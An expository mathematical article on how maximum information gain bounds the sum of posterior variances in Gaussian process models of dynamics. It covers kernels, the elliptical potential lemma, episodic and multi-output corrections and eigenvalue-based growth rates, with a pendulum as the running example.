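# Information gain and model error in Gaussian process models of dynamics

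## Gaussian process models of dynamics and what information gain measures

A Gaussian process model of dynamics predicts how a system will move next and attaches a variance to each prediction. Researchers in robotics, control and reinforcement learning use such models when they have no reliable equations for a system and must learn its behaviour from recorded motion. Data are usually scarce because a real robot can make only a limited number of trial runs, and the variance shows where the model lacks data. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, used this idea to build a method called PILCO. They point out that many different transition functions can fit a small data set. A planner that picks one of them will often make predictions far from the data, where they are essentially arbitrary but are treated as certain.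 A distribution over all the plausible functions accounts for how much their predictions differ.

The standard theoretical analysis of how much uncertainty can remain after a given amount of data uses the maximum information gain, which is the most that any n observations could reveal about the unknown function under the model's assumptions. The idea comes from experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing measurements. In *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) related it to the performance of learning algorithms that search for the maximum of an unknown function. Later work applied it to dynamics.

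### The learning problem

Time runs in discrete steps. At each step the system is in a state s, the controller applies an action a, and the next state is

s′ = f(s, a) + w,

where f is an unknown function and w is a random disturbance, drawn afresh at each step from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance λ in every coordinate. Data arrive in episodes: N runs of H steps each, which give n = NH transitions in all. The learner can choose the policy for each run but cannot put the system into any state it likes. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, stress this restriction, which separates learning dynamics from ordinary regression with freely chosen inputs.

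A pendulum will serve as the running case. In Pendulum-v1, a simulated test problem that the Farama Foundation documents, the pendulum starts in a random position and the controller has to swing it upright by applying a torque. The state has three coordinates: cos θ, sin θ and the angular velocity, which the Farama Foundation lists as running from −8 to 8. The action is a single torque between −2 and 2. A dynamics model therefore takes d = 4 numbers as input and has to predict three. (The simulator has no need of the disturbance w; imagine small gusts of air.)

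Researchers usually fit a separate Gaussian process to each output coordinate. Deisenroth and colleagues train theirs on the change in state rather than the next state, so that far from the data the model predicts that the state stays where it is instead of jumping to zero. From here on, f stands for one output coordinate and x = (s, a) for the combined input.

### Posterior mean and posterior variance

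A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function and a kernel specify it completely. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance, before any data, between the function's values at x and x′. Take the prior mean to be zero and scale the kernel so that k(x, x) is at most 1. After n transitions with inputs x₁, …, xₙ and observed outputs y = (y₁, …, yₙ), the distribution is again a GP, with mean and variance

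μ_n(x) = k_n(x)ᵀ (K_n + λI)⁻¹ y

σ_n²(x) = k(x, x) − k_n(x)ᵀ (K_n + λI)⁻¹ k_n(x).

Here k_n(x) is the vector of covariances between x and each past input, K_n is the n × n kernel matrix of the past inputs, and I is the identity matrix. Rasmussen and Williams (2006) derive both formulas in the chapter *Regression* of the standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*.

The mean is a weighted sum of past outputs. The vector k_n(x) gives more weight to transitions whose inputs resemble x. The inverse matrix corrects for overlap among them, so that ten near-copies of one transition do not count as ten separate pieces of evidence, and λ keeps the mean from fitting the noise. In the variance, the first term is the prior variance and the second is the amount by which the data reduce it. Far from every past input, k_n(x) and the second term are close to zero, so the variance is close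 to its prior value.

Suppose k(x, x) = 1 and λ = 0.01, so that the noise's standard deviation is a tenth of the function's prior standard deviation. One observation at x lowers σ²(x) from 1 to λ/(1 + λ), or about 0.0099. After m observations at x, σ²(x) is λ/(m + λ), which is about 0.0001 when m = 100.

This variance is the epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from lack of data. The variance of the observed next state is σ_n²(x) + λ, and the noise variance λ does not shrink with more data. In the example, after a hundred repeats nearly all the remaining spread in the next state is noise, so an explorer has little reason to try that input again. How accurately the model separates the two parts depends on the kernel. *Regression* gives an example with data from a GP whose noise had standard deviation 0.1. When the model assumed a function that varies about three times too fast, the fitted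 noise fell to 0.00005, because the model treated the scatter as variation in f. With a function three times too slow, the fitted noise rose to 0.89.

The formula for σ_n² does not contain the outputs y, so for a fixed kernel and a fixed λ, the epistemic uncertainty depends only on which inputs the system visited. This makes it possible to bound the uncertainty before any data arrive, and everything that follows relies on this. In practice, people often fit the kernel's parameters and the noise level to the data, as Deisenroth and colleagues do, and then the outputs do affect σ_n. In a dynamics model, the output of one step is also part of the input to the next. Nobody can know in advance which inputs the pendulum will visit, so a bound fixed beforehand has to hold for every path it might take.

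The path affects how quickly σ_n falls. In a pendulum experiment by Sukhija and colleagues, the largest σ_n over the reachable inputs fell more slowly when the controller chose torques at random than when it planned runs towards uncertain regions.

### Three kernels

The kernel encodes what the modeller assumes about f, and three choices cover most of the theory.

The linear kernel is

k(x, x′) = xᵀx′,

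with inputs rescaled to length at most 1. It produces functions of the form f(x) = wᵀx with random Gaussian weights w, so only d numbers are unknown. For the pendulum this is less crude than it sounds. Over a short time step gravity changes the angular velocity in proportion to sin θ, and the torque changes it in proportion to its own size, so the next angular velocity is close to linear in the four inputs as long as it stays within its limits. The next value of cos θ is not, since it involves the product of sin θ and the angular velocity.

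The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called the squared exponential, depends only on the distance r between the two inputs:

k(x, x′) = exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)).

The lengthscale ℓ is roughly how far the input must move before the function can change substantially. Functions drawn from this GP are smooth, with derivatives of every order. PILCO uses this kernel with a separate lengthscale for each input coordinate, so the model can represent an f that is sensitive to the torque, for example, but nearly flat in another coordinate.

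The Matérn kernel adds a smoothness parameter ν > 0:

k(x, x′) = (2^(1−ν)/Γ(ν)) · z^ν · Bessel_ν(z), with z = √(2ν) r/ℓ,

where Γ is the gamma function and Bessel_ν the modified Bessel function of the second kind. For half-integer ν the formula collapses to something much friendlier:

- ν = 1/2: exp(−r/ℓ)
- ν = 3/2: (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ)
- ν = 5/2: (1 + √5 r/ℓ + 5r²/(3ℓ²)) exp(−√5 r/ℓ)

A GP with a Matérn kernel is k times mean-square differentiable exactly when the smoothness parameter ν is greater than k. At ν = 1/2 the functions are continuous but jagged, like the path of a particle in Brownian motion, and as ν goes to infinity the kernel converges to the RBF kernel.

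Rasmussen and Williams cite the statistician Michael Stein's argument that the RBF kernel is unrealistically smooth for many physical processes, and that the Matérn family is the better default. They add that with finite, noisy data it is probably very hard to distinguish values of ν from 7/2 upwards from each other or from the RBF kernel. Because the growth of the maximum information gain depends on ν, two models that fit the same data about equally well can have rather different theoretical guarantees.

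### Information gain

The mutual information between two random quantities is the average reduction in uncertainty about one of them from learning the other, with uncertainty measured by entropy. For a GP the calculation takes three steps. A Gaussian vector with covariance matrix Σ has entropy ½ log det(2πeΣ). Before anyone knows f, the outputs y have covariance K_n + λI. Once f is known, only the noise is left, with covariance λI. The difference between the two entropies is the information gain:

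I(y; f) = ½ log det(K_n + λI) − ½ log det(λI) = ½ log det(I + K_n/λ).

Like σ_n, it depends on the inputs and not on the outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

In the example with λ = 0.01, one observation carries ½ log 101, or about 2.31 nats. A second observation at the same input adds only 0.34. If the second input is a little under half a lengthscale away, where the RBF kernel gives a correlation of 0.9, it adds 1.52, and if it is many lengthscales away, it adds the full 2.31. A hundred transitions recorded while the pendulum hangs still with no torque carry about 4.6 nats in total, whereas a hundred transitions at mutually distant inputs would carry about 231. The information gain is thus a count of observations in which each one is discounted for what could already be inferred from the earlier ones. A bounded region contains only a limited number of inputs that are far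 apart relative to the lengthscale, so once these have been observed, every further observation is partly redundant.

The maximum information gain is the largest value that any n inputs in the domain can give:

γ_n = max over x₁, …, xₙ of ½ log det(I + K_n/λ).

γ_n depends on the kernel, the domain, the noise variance and n, but not on anything that happens during learning. (Some papers omit the factor ½. If several output coordinates have independent GPs with the same kernel and noise, the total information is the sum over coordinates.) Finding the best n inputs exactly is NP-hard, so it is impractical for large problems. Srinivas and colleagues show that the greedy rule of always observing next where σ is largest achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the maximum. The rule needs no outputs, so one can run it on a computer before the first experiment and divide the resulting information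 gain by 0.63 to get an upper bound on γ_n.

The maximum information gain is a pessimistic measure. For example, a controller that has learned to hold the pendulum upright stays near one state and collects little new information. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an expected information gain, which averages over the inputs that a particular algorithm visits and never exceeds the maximum. This expected gain depends on the algorithm and the system, so people still use the maximum when they want an explicit rate.

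### Two assumptions about the true function

So far f has been treated as random. The Bayesian setting assumes that the true f is in fact a sample from the GP that the learner uses as a prior, and that the noise is Gaussian with known variance. Flynn and colleagues analyse dynamics in this setting, with an independent sample for each state coordinate.

In the frequentist setting, f is a fixed, unknown function of limited complexity. Every kernel k defines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of weighted sums of the functions k(xᵢ, ·) and their limits. The RKHS norm measures how complex a function is relative to the kernel. For the linear kernel, the norm of wᵀx is the length of w, and for the RBF and Matérn kernels, rapid wiggles make the norm large. The assumption is that the norm of f is at most some number B. Sukhija and colleagues prove their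 guarantees for GP dynamics under this assumption, applied to each state coordinate.

Neither setting contains the other. For kernels with infinitely many degrees of freedom, such as the RBF and Matérn kernels, a function drawn from the GP has infinite RKHS norm with probability one, as Srinivas and colleagues note. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny, 2020) gives a representation that shows why. A random draw is an infinite sum of fixed functions with independent standard normal coefficients, and its squared norm is the sum of the squared coefficients, which diverges. Draws from the GP are therefore rougher than any function in the RKHS. With a linear kernel, a draw has only d coefficients, so its norm is finite.

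The frequentist description seems more natural for the pendulum, since f is determined by gravity and the length of the rod rather than drawn at random. It also allows noise that is not exactly Gaussian. But it requires a value for B, which the data do not supply, and its known error bounds are wider.

The formulas for μ_n and σ_n are the same in both settings. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) covers such equivalences at book length. In regression, for instance, the posterior mean also minimises the squared error on the data plus λ times the squared RKHS norm, a definition that involves no probability. When f is fixed, γ_n is no longer a mutual information about the true system, but ½ log det(I + K_n/λ) is still a well-defined property of the kernel and the inputs, and it bounds σ_n as before.

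The quantity γ_n is linked to the error of a dynamics model because it limits the model's total epistemic uncertainty over n transitions, whatever path the system takes. If γ_n grows more slowly than n, the average uncertainty per transition must fall. How fast it falls, and whether that is fast enough to support predictions many steps ahead, depends on whether γ_n grows like a power of log n or like a power of n.

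## How information gain caps the sum of posterior variances

Together, n transitions carry ½ log det(I + K_n/λ) nats of information. This total is also the sum of the information each transition adds when it arrives, which depends only on the model's posterior variance at the input just beforehand. Since γ_n limits the total, it also limits the sum of these variances.

### The chain rule

Suppose the model already contains i − 1 transitions and the system now reaches the input x_i. Write v_i for σ²_{i−1}(x_i), the epistemic variance at x_i just before the i-th output arrives. The model's variance for that output is v_i + λ. For someone who knew f, it would be λ alone. The information in the output is the difference between the two entropies:

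½ log(2πe(v_i + λ)) − ½ log(2πeλ) = ½ log(1 + v_i/λ).

Srinivas and colleagues add these terms up by induction, which gives the identity

½ log det(I + K_n/λ) = ½ Σ log(1 + v_i/λ),

with the sum running from i = 1 to n. With λ = 0.01, it reproduces the earlier figures of 2.31 nats for a first observation (v = 1) and 0.34 for a repeat (v = 0.0099).

Each observation's contribution to the information gain depends only on the ratio of its epistemic variance v_i to the noise variance λ. When v_i is far below λ, the contribution is close to v_i/(2λ), so halving v_i roughly halves the contribution. When v_i is far above λ, halving v_i reduces the contribution by only about 0.35 nats.

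The identity holds even though each input depends on earlier outputs, because adding the row and column for x_i to the matrix I + K_{i−1}/λ multiplies its determinant by 1 + v_i/λ however x_i was generated. The identity therefore holds for every path the system takes, and in the frequentist setting as well.

### From information to variance

The identity contains logarithms of variances, and an error bound needs the variances themselves. As a function of v, log(1 + v/λ) is concave, so between v = 0 and v = 1 its graph lies above the straight line that joins its endpoints. The endpoints have heights 0 and log(1 + 1/λ). Hence, for any v between 0 and 1,

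v ≤ log(1 + v/λ) / log(1 + 1/λ).

Every v_i is in this range, because the prior variance k(x, x) is at most 1 and data never increase it. Summing over the path and applying the chain rule gives the central inequality:

Σ σ²_{i−1}(x_i) ≤ C · ½ log det(I + K_n/λ) ≤ C γ_n, where C = 2/log(1 + 1/λ).

C is about 2.89 when λ = 1 and 0.43 when λ = 0.01. Less noise makes C smaller but γ_n larger. (The constant in Srinivas and colleagues is four times C, because they sum the squares of regrets that can be twice as large as the error bound.)

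Two extreme cases show how loose the inequality is. In one, the system stays at a single input for 100 steps, and in the other, it visits 100 inputs whose function values are uncorrelated under the prior. The bound in the last column uses the information gain of the inputs visited in each case.

| Inputs | λ | Information gain (nats) | Sum of variances | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input, 100 times | 1 | 2.31 | 5.19 | 6.66 |
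| 100 uncorrelated inputs | 1 | 34.66 | 100 | 100 |
| One input, 100 times | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.05 | 2.00 |
| 100 uncorrelated inputs | 0.01 | 230.76 | 100 | 100 |

For the single input with λ = 1, the variances are 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/100, and they add up to 5.19. With uncorrelated inputs, no observation reduces the variance anywhere else, so every v_i equals 1 and the inequality becomes an equality, which means no smaller constant could work for all kernels. The bound is useless for these inputs, though, because 100 variances that are each at most 1 cannot add up to more than 100. The inequality is informative only when the kernel lets one observation reduce the variance at other inputs.

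Replacing the actual information gain by γ_n loosens the bound more. If the domain contains 100 uncorrelated inputs, then C γ_100 = 100 whichever path the system takes, even if it never moves.

The sum of variances is also at least 2λ times the information gain of the same inputs, because log(1 + v/λ) is at most v/λ. Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, accordingly describe the sum as scaling with the information gain, which they define without the factor ½. The constants in the lower and upper bounds are 2 and 2.89 when λ = 1. With less noise, at λ = 0.01, they are 0.02 and 0.43, so the information gain determines the sum only to within a factor of about 22.

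Together, the two inequalities show that the largest average variance any n inputs can produce lies between 2λ γ_n/n and C γ_n/n. This maximum goes to zero exactly when γ_n grows more slowly than n, and the average variance then goes to zero whatever the inputs. If γ_n grows in proportion to n, then for every n there are inputs that keep the average above a fixed positive level.

### The sum of standard deviations

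Bounds on the model's error are multiples of σ rather than σ²: at each input the error is at most β_n σ_n(x), where β_n is the confidence multiplier. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality converts one sum into the other. The square of a sum of n numbers is at most n times the sum of their squares, so

Σ σ_{i−1}(x_i) ≤ √(n Σ σ²_{i−1}(x_i)) ≤ √(C n γ_n).

For one input visited 100 times with λ = 1, the standard deviations add up to 18.6 and the bound is 25.8.

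Dividing by n shows that the average standard deviation is at most √(C γ_n/n). If γ_n grows like a power of log n, this bound falls like 1/√n up to logarithmic factors, so four times as much data roughly halves it. If γ_n grows like √n, the bound falls like n^(−1/4), and halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

### The elliptical potential lemma

For the linear kernel, the inequality is called the elliptical potential lemma and predates its use with Gaussian processes. It is a standard tool for linear bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward that is a noisy linear function of it. Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori (2020), in *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited*, trace the lemma to textbooks on online learning and call it a key component of regret analysis for linear bandits.

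With a linear kernel, the n × n kernel matrix gives way to the d × d matrix V_i = λI + x₁x₁ᵀ + … + x_i x_iᵀ, and the posterior variance becomes

σ_i²(x) = λ xᵀ V_i⁻¹ x.

The inputs at which this variance has a given value form an ellipsoid, hence the name. The ratio det V_n/det V_0 equals det(I + K_n/λ). For inputs of length at most 1, the lemma in its usual form, as in *Logistic Bandits with Õ(√(dT)) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions* (2026), is

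Σ min{1, v_i/λ} ≤ 2 log(det V_n/det V_0) ≤ 2d log(1 + n/(dλ)).

The proof in *Almost Optimal Batch-Regret Tradeoff for Batch Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) takes two lines. Each new input multiplies the determinant by 1 + v_i/λ, and log(1 + z) is at least z/2 when z is between 0 and 1. The last step of the lemma bounds γ_n using the d eigenvalues of V_n, which sum to at most dλ + n. Their product is largest when they are all equal, so γ_n ≤ (d/2) log(1 + n/(dλ)).

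The usual lemma measures variance in units of the noise and cuts each term off at 1, whereas the GP inequality relies on v_i being at most 1. Srinivas and colleagues have a version that covers both, with any cutoff α > 0:

Σ min{v_i/λ, α} ≤ (2α/log(1 + α)) γ_n.

Setting α = 1/λ recovers the central inequality, and setting α = 1 gives the elliptical potential lemma with a factor of 2.89 in front of γ_n instead of the usual 4.

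For a pendulum model with a linear kernel, d = 4. With λ = 0.01 and n = 1,000, γ_n is at most 20.3 nats, and the variances along any path add up to at most 8.8, compared with a conceivable maximum of 1,000. The average variance is therefore below 0.009, less than the noise variance of 0.01. The average standard deviation is at most 0.094, against 0.1 for the noise.

A variant of the lemma bounds the number of transitions with large uncertainty instead of the sum of the variances. Whenever the epistemic variance exceeds the noise variance, the new transition at least doubles the determinant, which can double only a limited number of times. *Norm-Agnostic Linear Bandits* (2022) derives a limit of (2d/log 2) log(1 + 1/(λ log 2)) such transitions. For the linear pendulum model, the limit is 57, however long the pendulum runs.

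The same argument works for any kernel. Suppose v_i is at least ε at m steps. Each of these steps contributes at least ½ log(1 + ε/λ) nats, and would contribute no less if the model had been fitted only to the earlier such steps. So m ≤ 2γ_m/log(1 + ε/λ). If γ_m grows more slowly than m, only finitely many values of m satisfy this bound, so for any fixed ε > 0, v_i eventually stays below ε along the path.

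The usual lemma caps each variance ratio at 1, which hides a difficulty when the prior is very wide compared with the noise. The first visit in each new direction then has an enormous variance ratio but counts as only 1. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) proves a generalised lemma that covers this case. It replaces the log-determinant with a family of expressions, Tr(V_0^(−q) − V_n^(−q))/q, which tend to the log-determinant as q goes to zero. The paper's regret analysis uses q = ½ to control the sum of standard deviations.

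### Only the inputs on the path count

All these inequalities limit σ only at the inputs the system visits, at the time it visits them. If a pendulum hangs still for 100 steps with λ = 0.01, the variances along its path add up to 1.05, and nearly all of that comes from the first step. Under an RBF kernel with a short lengthscale, the variance at the upright position is still close to 1.

The inequalities also don't determine when large uncertainties occur. The pendulum could hang still for 10,000 steps, and then a new policy could swing it up into states where the model is as uncertain as it was at the start. The average variance over the path would barely change, but every prediction needed for the swing-up would be poor.

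A learner that can choose its inputs freely can turn the average into a guarantee for the whole domain. Suppose it always picks the input with the largest σ. Variances never increase, so the largest variance remaining anywhere is no greater than any of the variances it has already met, and therefore no greater than their average:

max over x of σ²_{n−1}(x) ≤ C γ_n/n.

A robot does not have this freedom, so exploration algorithms for dynamics have to plan runs that pass through uncertain regions. Their guarantees apply only to what the system can reach.

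### When the model stays frozen during a run

The chain rule assumes that the GP is updated after each transition. In episodic learning, the learner usually fixes the policy before a run and refits the GP afterwards. The relevant variance at every step of run k is therefore that of the GP used to plan the policy, which was fitted to the first (k − 1)H transitions. This frozen variance at x_i, which we denote u_i, is at least v_i and can be much larger.

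If a new system stays at one input throughout its first run, with H = 100 and λ = 1, the frozen variance is 1 at every step and the sum is 100. With updates after each step, the sum would be 5.19. The information gain is 2.31 nats in both cases, so the uncorrected bound of 6.66 fails for the frozen sum.

The simplest correction is a factor of H. Consider only the first step of every run. These N inputs form a sequence of their own, and at each of them the frozen model already contains all the earlier ones, so their frozen variances add up to at most C γ_N. The same holds for the second steps, the third steps and so on up to H, which gives

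Σ u_i ≤ C H γ_N.

In the example this is exactly 100. Dividing by n = NH shows how much the correction weakens the bound. The average frozen variance is at most C γ_N/N, as if each run had supplied a single transition. For the linear pendulum model with λ = 0.01, the guarantee for the average is the same after a thousand runs of 200 steps as after a thousand single steps.

Another correction replaces H by an exponential. Let J be the information that the transitions within a run carry, given all earlier runs. What they reveal about the value of f at one input cannot exceed J. For a Gaussian that amount is half the logarithm of the ratio between the old and the new variance, so the frozen variance is at most e^(2J) times the updated one. If no run carries more than J nats, then

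Σ u_i ≤ e^(2J) C γ_n.

Late in training this inflation is small. A run that carries 0.1 nats of information inflates the variances by at most 22%. At the start the limit can be too loose to be useful. For the linear pendulum model, the bound on γ_200 is 17 nats, which limits the inflation only to a factor of e^34.

Only a limited number of runs can be very informative, however, so we can bound them separately. Let m be the number of runs that yield more than half a nat of information. Each of these adds at most H to the sum, and every other run has an inflation factor of at most e, so the sum is at most mH + e C γ_n. By the counting argument above, m ≤ 2γ_{mH}. If γ grows sublinearly, this limits m, so the extra term mH from freezing the model stays bounded however many runs follow. *Bilinear Exponential Family of MDPs* (2022) gives a bound of the same shape for a class of models with linear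 structure, where H multiplies only a term that does not grow with the number of runs.

The one-off term in the refined bound can still be large. For the linear pendulum model with H = 200 and λ = 0.01, m is at most 49, so this term is at most 9,800. The crude bound, which uses the plain factor of H, is about 1,760 after a thousand runs. The refined bound grows more slowly, but the crude bound is smaller for any number of runs a real robot could perform.

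Bayrooti, Prorok and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, prove a correction for the sum of standard deviations. Their argument limits the ratio of frozen to updated variance by one plus the sum of the frozen variances met so far in the run. As printed, it omits a division by the noise variance. With λ = 0.01, one observation at an input reduces the variance there by a factor of 101, and the printed formula allows a factor of 2. With the division restored, the same steps give, for a single output,

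Σ √u_i ≤ √( C γ_n (n + C H² γ_N/λ) ).

Once n is much larger than the term with H², the horizon has a negligible effect and the bound is essentially the same as with constant updating. How soon that happens depends heavily on the noise. For the linear pendulum model with H = 200 and λ = 0.01, the two terms become equal only after about 270,000 runs.

### Several state coordinates

If each of the p state coordinates (three for the pendulum) has its own independent GP, with the same kernel and noise for all, the inequality holds for each coordinate. Let σ(x) now be the vector of the p standard deviations, so that ‖σ(x)‖² is the sum of the p variances. The sum of ‖σ(x)‖² along the path is at most C p γ_n with constant updating, and C p H γ_N with a frozen model.

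Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, define a measure of model complexity that makes sense for models other than GPs too. Imagine an adversary who picks H inputs for each of N runs, with the aim of keeping the model uncertain for as long as possible. The complexity is the largest total the adversary can achieve:

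M_N = max over D₁, …, D_N of Σ_k Σ_{x in D_k} ‖σ(x) after the first k − 1 runs‖².

Each D_k is a set of H inputs. M_N is small if the model's uncertainty shrinks quickly after an observation and the model generalises well across the domain. If the model does not generalise at all, M_N is of order NHp, and Curi and colleagues conclude that there is then no hope of finding the best policy. They note that M_N is in general impossible to compute, so for neural networks it is defined but has no numerical value. For GPs, they bound M_N through the maximum information gain, which makes their regret bound explicit.

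With independent GPs, the argument for frozen models gives M_N ≤ C p H γ_N directly. For linear kernels on the pendulum, with a thousand runs of 200 steps and λ = 0.01, this bound is about 5,300, while the largest conceivable value of M_N is 600,000. Curi and colleagues derive a looser bound. They treat the index of the output coordinate as an additional input to a single GP and then multiply by Hp, so p enters twice when the coordinates are independent.

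Independent GPs don't model correlations between state coordinates, which often change together. In the pendulum, for example, cos θ and sin θ change through the same rotation. Bayrooti and colleagues instead use a single GP with correlated outputs. In their multi-output lemma, they bound the sum of ‖σ(x_i)‖² by C times the joint information gain, where C is the same constant as for one output. This bound holds for uncorrelated outputs but not in general. If two outputs are always equal, each with prior variance 1, and both are observed once with λ = 1, their variances add up to 2. The information gain is ½ log 3, or 0.55 nats, so the lemma's bound is only 1.585. The proof adds the logarithms as if each output carried separate information, so it counts their shared information twice.

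A larger constant repairs the lemma. Let S be the largest eigenvalue that the prior covariance matrix of the p outputs has at any input; it lies between 1 and p when every output has prior variance 1. Applying the concavity argument to the eigenvalues of the posterior covariance matrix, instead of to the individual variances, gives

Σ ‖σ_{i−1}(x_i)‖² ≤ (2S/log(1 + S/λ)) × joint information gain.

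In the example, S = 2 and the bound is exactly 2. *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (2020) proves a related matrix version for linear models. That version's constant does not depend on the number of outputs, but it requires the total prior variance across outputs to be at most the noise variance. This is rarely true of a dynamics model before it has data.

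The repair does not change how the bound grows with n, but it weakens the claim that modelling correlations removes the dependence on the number of state coordinates, because strongly correlated outputs lower the joint information gain and also raise S. Modelling correlations can still help in practice. When Bayrooti and colleagues simulated an agent navigating a maze, a Matérn model with ν = 3/2 lost substantially more reward without the correlations than with them.

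## How a kernel's smoothness determines the growth of information gain

The information gain depends on the inputs only through the eigenvalues e₁, …, e_n of the kernel matrix K_n:

½ log det(I + K_n/λ) = ½ Σ log(1 + e_i/λ).

The eigenvalues of K_n sum to at most n because every diagonal entry is at most 1. The gain depends on how evenly this total is spread among them. For n uncorrelated inputs with prior variance 1, every eigenvalue is 1 and the gain grows in proportion to n. If only D eigenvalues are nonzero, the gain is at most (D/2) log(1 + n/(Dλ)), which is the bound for the linear kernel with D in place of d.

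When a kernel is smooth, function values at neighbouring inputs are almost equal, so the columns of K_n nearly repeat one another and a few eigenvalues make up almost all of the total. Each eigenvector defines a direction, which is a weighted combination of function values. Once the data have determined the directions with large eigenvalues, the function varies so little along the others that the noise hides the variation. As n grows, the eigenvalues grow too, and the variation exceeds the noise along more directions. The growth rate of γ_n depends on how quickly the number of these directions increases.

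### Mercer eigenvalues

The kernel matrix changes with the inputs, so a general bound needs a version of its eigenvalues that belongs to the kernel itself. Choose a probability distribution P over the inputs. Consider the operation that turns a function g into a new function, whose value at x is the average of k(x, x′) g(x′) over x′ drawn from P. The eigenfunctions φ_j are the functions that this operation only rescales, and the Mercer eigenvalues κ_j are the scaling factors, listed in decreasing order. With each φ_j scaled so that its square averages 1 under P, Mercer's theorem states that a continuous kernel on a compact domain equals

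k(x, x′) = Σ κ_j φ_j(x) φ_j(x′).

A draw from the GP is a sum of the fixed functions √κ_j φ_j with unit-variance random weights, so κ_j is the prior variance along φ_j. When n is large and the inputs are drawn from P, the j-th eigenvalue of K_n is close to n κ_j, so the signal along φ_j exceeds the noise roughly when κ_j exceeds λ/n.

For example, if a pendulum model's only inputs are cos θ and sin θ, its kernel is an RBF with lengthscale 1, and P is uniform over the circle, then the eigenfunctions are the constant 1 and the waves √2 cos mθ and √2 sin mθ. The constant has eigenvalue 0.466, and the two waves for each m from 1 to 6 share eigenvalues of about 0.208, 0.050, 0.0082, 0.0010, 0.0001 and 0.000008. With n = 1,000 and λ = 0.01, the threshold λ/n is 0.00001, so eleven directions have eigenvalues above it, namely the constant and the waves up to m = 5.

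The count is very different for a rougher kernel on the same circle, where 357 directions exceed the threshold. This kernel is the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 and lengthscale 1, wrapped around the circle and rescaled so that k(x, x) = 1. Its eigenvalues are 0.317/(1 + m²).

### Spectral density

Exact Mercer eigenvalues are available for only a few domains. *Safe Active Learning for Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2022) describes the usual substitute, which is to bound them through the kernel's spectral density. When k depends only on the difference h between two inputs, it is a mixture of waves:

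k(h) = ∫ s(ξ) cos(2π ξ·h) dξ.

The spectral density s(ξ) is the function's prior variance at frequency ξ. For the Matérn kernel it falls as |ξ|^(−(2ν+d)) at high frequencies, and for the RBF kernel it is proportional to exp(−2π²ℓ²|ξ|²).

A rough count connects the two descriptions. A unit cube in d dimensions has room for about R^d distinct waves with frequencies up to R, so the m-th wave has a frequency of about m^(1/d). Substituting this into s gives Matérn eigenvalues that fall like m^(−(2ν+d)/d), which is the correct rate. For the RBF kernel, the same substitution gives exp(−c m^(2/d)), which is too fast because a wave that stops at the edges of a cube contains a little of every frequency and so picks up variance from the low frequencies, where s is large. The true decay is closer to exp(−c m^(1/d) log m), which Janz and colleagues obtain from classical results by Harold Widom.

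The bound on Matérn eigenvalues in *Bandit optimisation of functions in the Matérn kernel RKHS* (2020) requires P to have bounded support and a bounded density. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) finds that the interpolation estimates in another proof of these decay rates need ν ≥ 1 when d is even. The pendulum has four inputs, so that proof covers ν = 3/2 and ν = 5/2 but not ν = 1/2.

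### Inputs drawn at random

Seeger, Kakade and Foster (2008) bounded the information gain for inputs drawn independently from P. As Janz and colleagues restate it, their argument starts from an inequality that holds for any inputs:

½ log det(I + K_n/λ) ≤ ½ Σ_j log(1 + (κ_j/λ) Σ_t φ_j(x_t)²).

We can derive this bound by replacing the n × n matrix with one whose rows and columns correspond to eigenfunctions. This leaves the determinant unchanged, as it did for the linear kernel. The determinant of the new matrix is at most the product of its diagonal entries, which gives the right-hand side.

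Now average over the random inputs. The logarithm is concave, so its average is at most the logarithm of the average, and each φ_j(x_t)² averages 1. Hence

expected information gain ≤ ½ Σ_j log(1 + n κ_j/λ).

For the RBF model of the angle with λ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 38.2 nats at n = 1,000, compared with 2,308 nats for 1,000 uncorrelated inputs. Increasing n to 10,000 raises it by only 15 nats, to 52.9. For the rougher kernel, the same increase raises it from 556 to 1,766 nats.

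But a controller doesn't draw its inputs from a fixed distribution. It might hold the pendulum in a region where some φ_j(x)² is large, which could make the sum of φ_j(x_t)² far larger than n. A bound on γ_n has to allow for this possibility.

### Keeping D eigenfunctions

Vakili and colleagues deal with arbitrary inputs by assuming that no eigenfunction has a tall peak: there is a single number ψ such that |φ_j(x)| ≤ ψ for every j and every x. They then split the kernel in two. One part keeps the D eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues, and the other contains the rest. The prior variance of the discarded part is at most

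δ_D = ψ² Σ_{j>D} κ_j

at every input. Write K_P and K_O for the kernel matrices of the kept and discarded parts. The determinant factorises as

det(I + K_n/λ) = det(I + K_P/λ) · det(I + (I + K_P/λ)⁻¹ K_O/λ).

The kept part behaves like a linear kernel with D features, so it contributes at most (D/2) log(1 + n/(λD)). For the discarded part, the log-determinant is at most the trace of K_O/λ, and the trace is at most n δ_D/λ. Together,

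γ_n ≤ (D/2) log(1 + n/(λD)) + n δ_D/(2λ).

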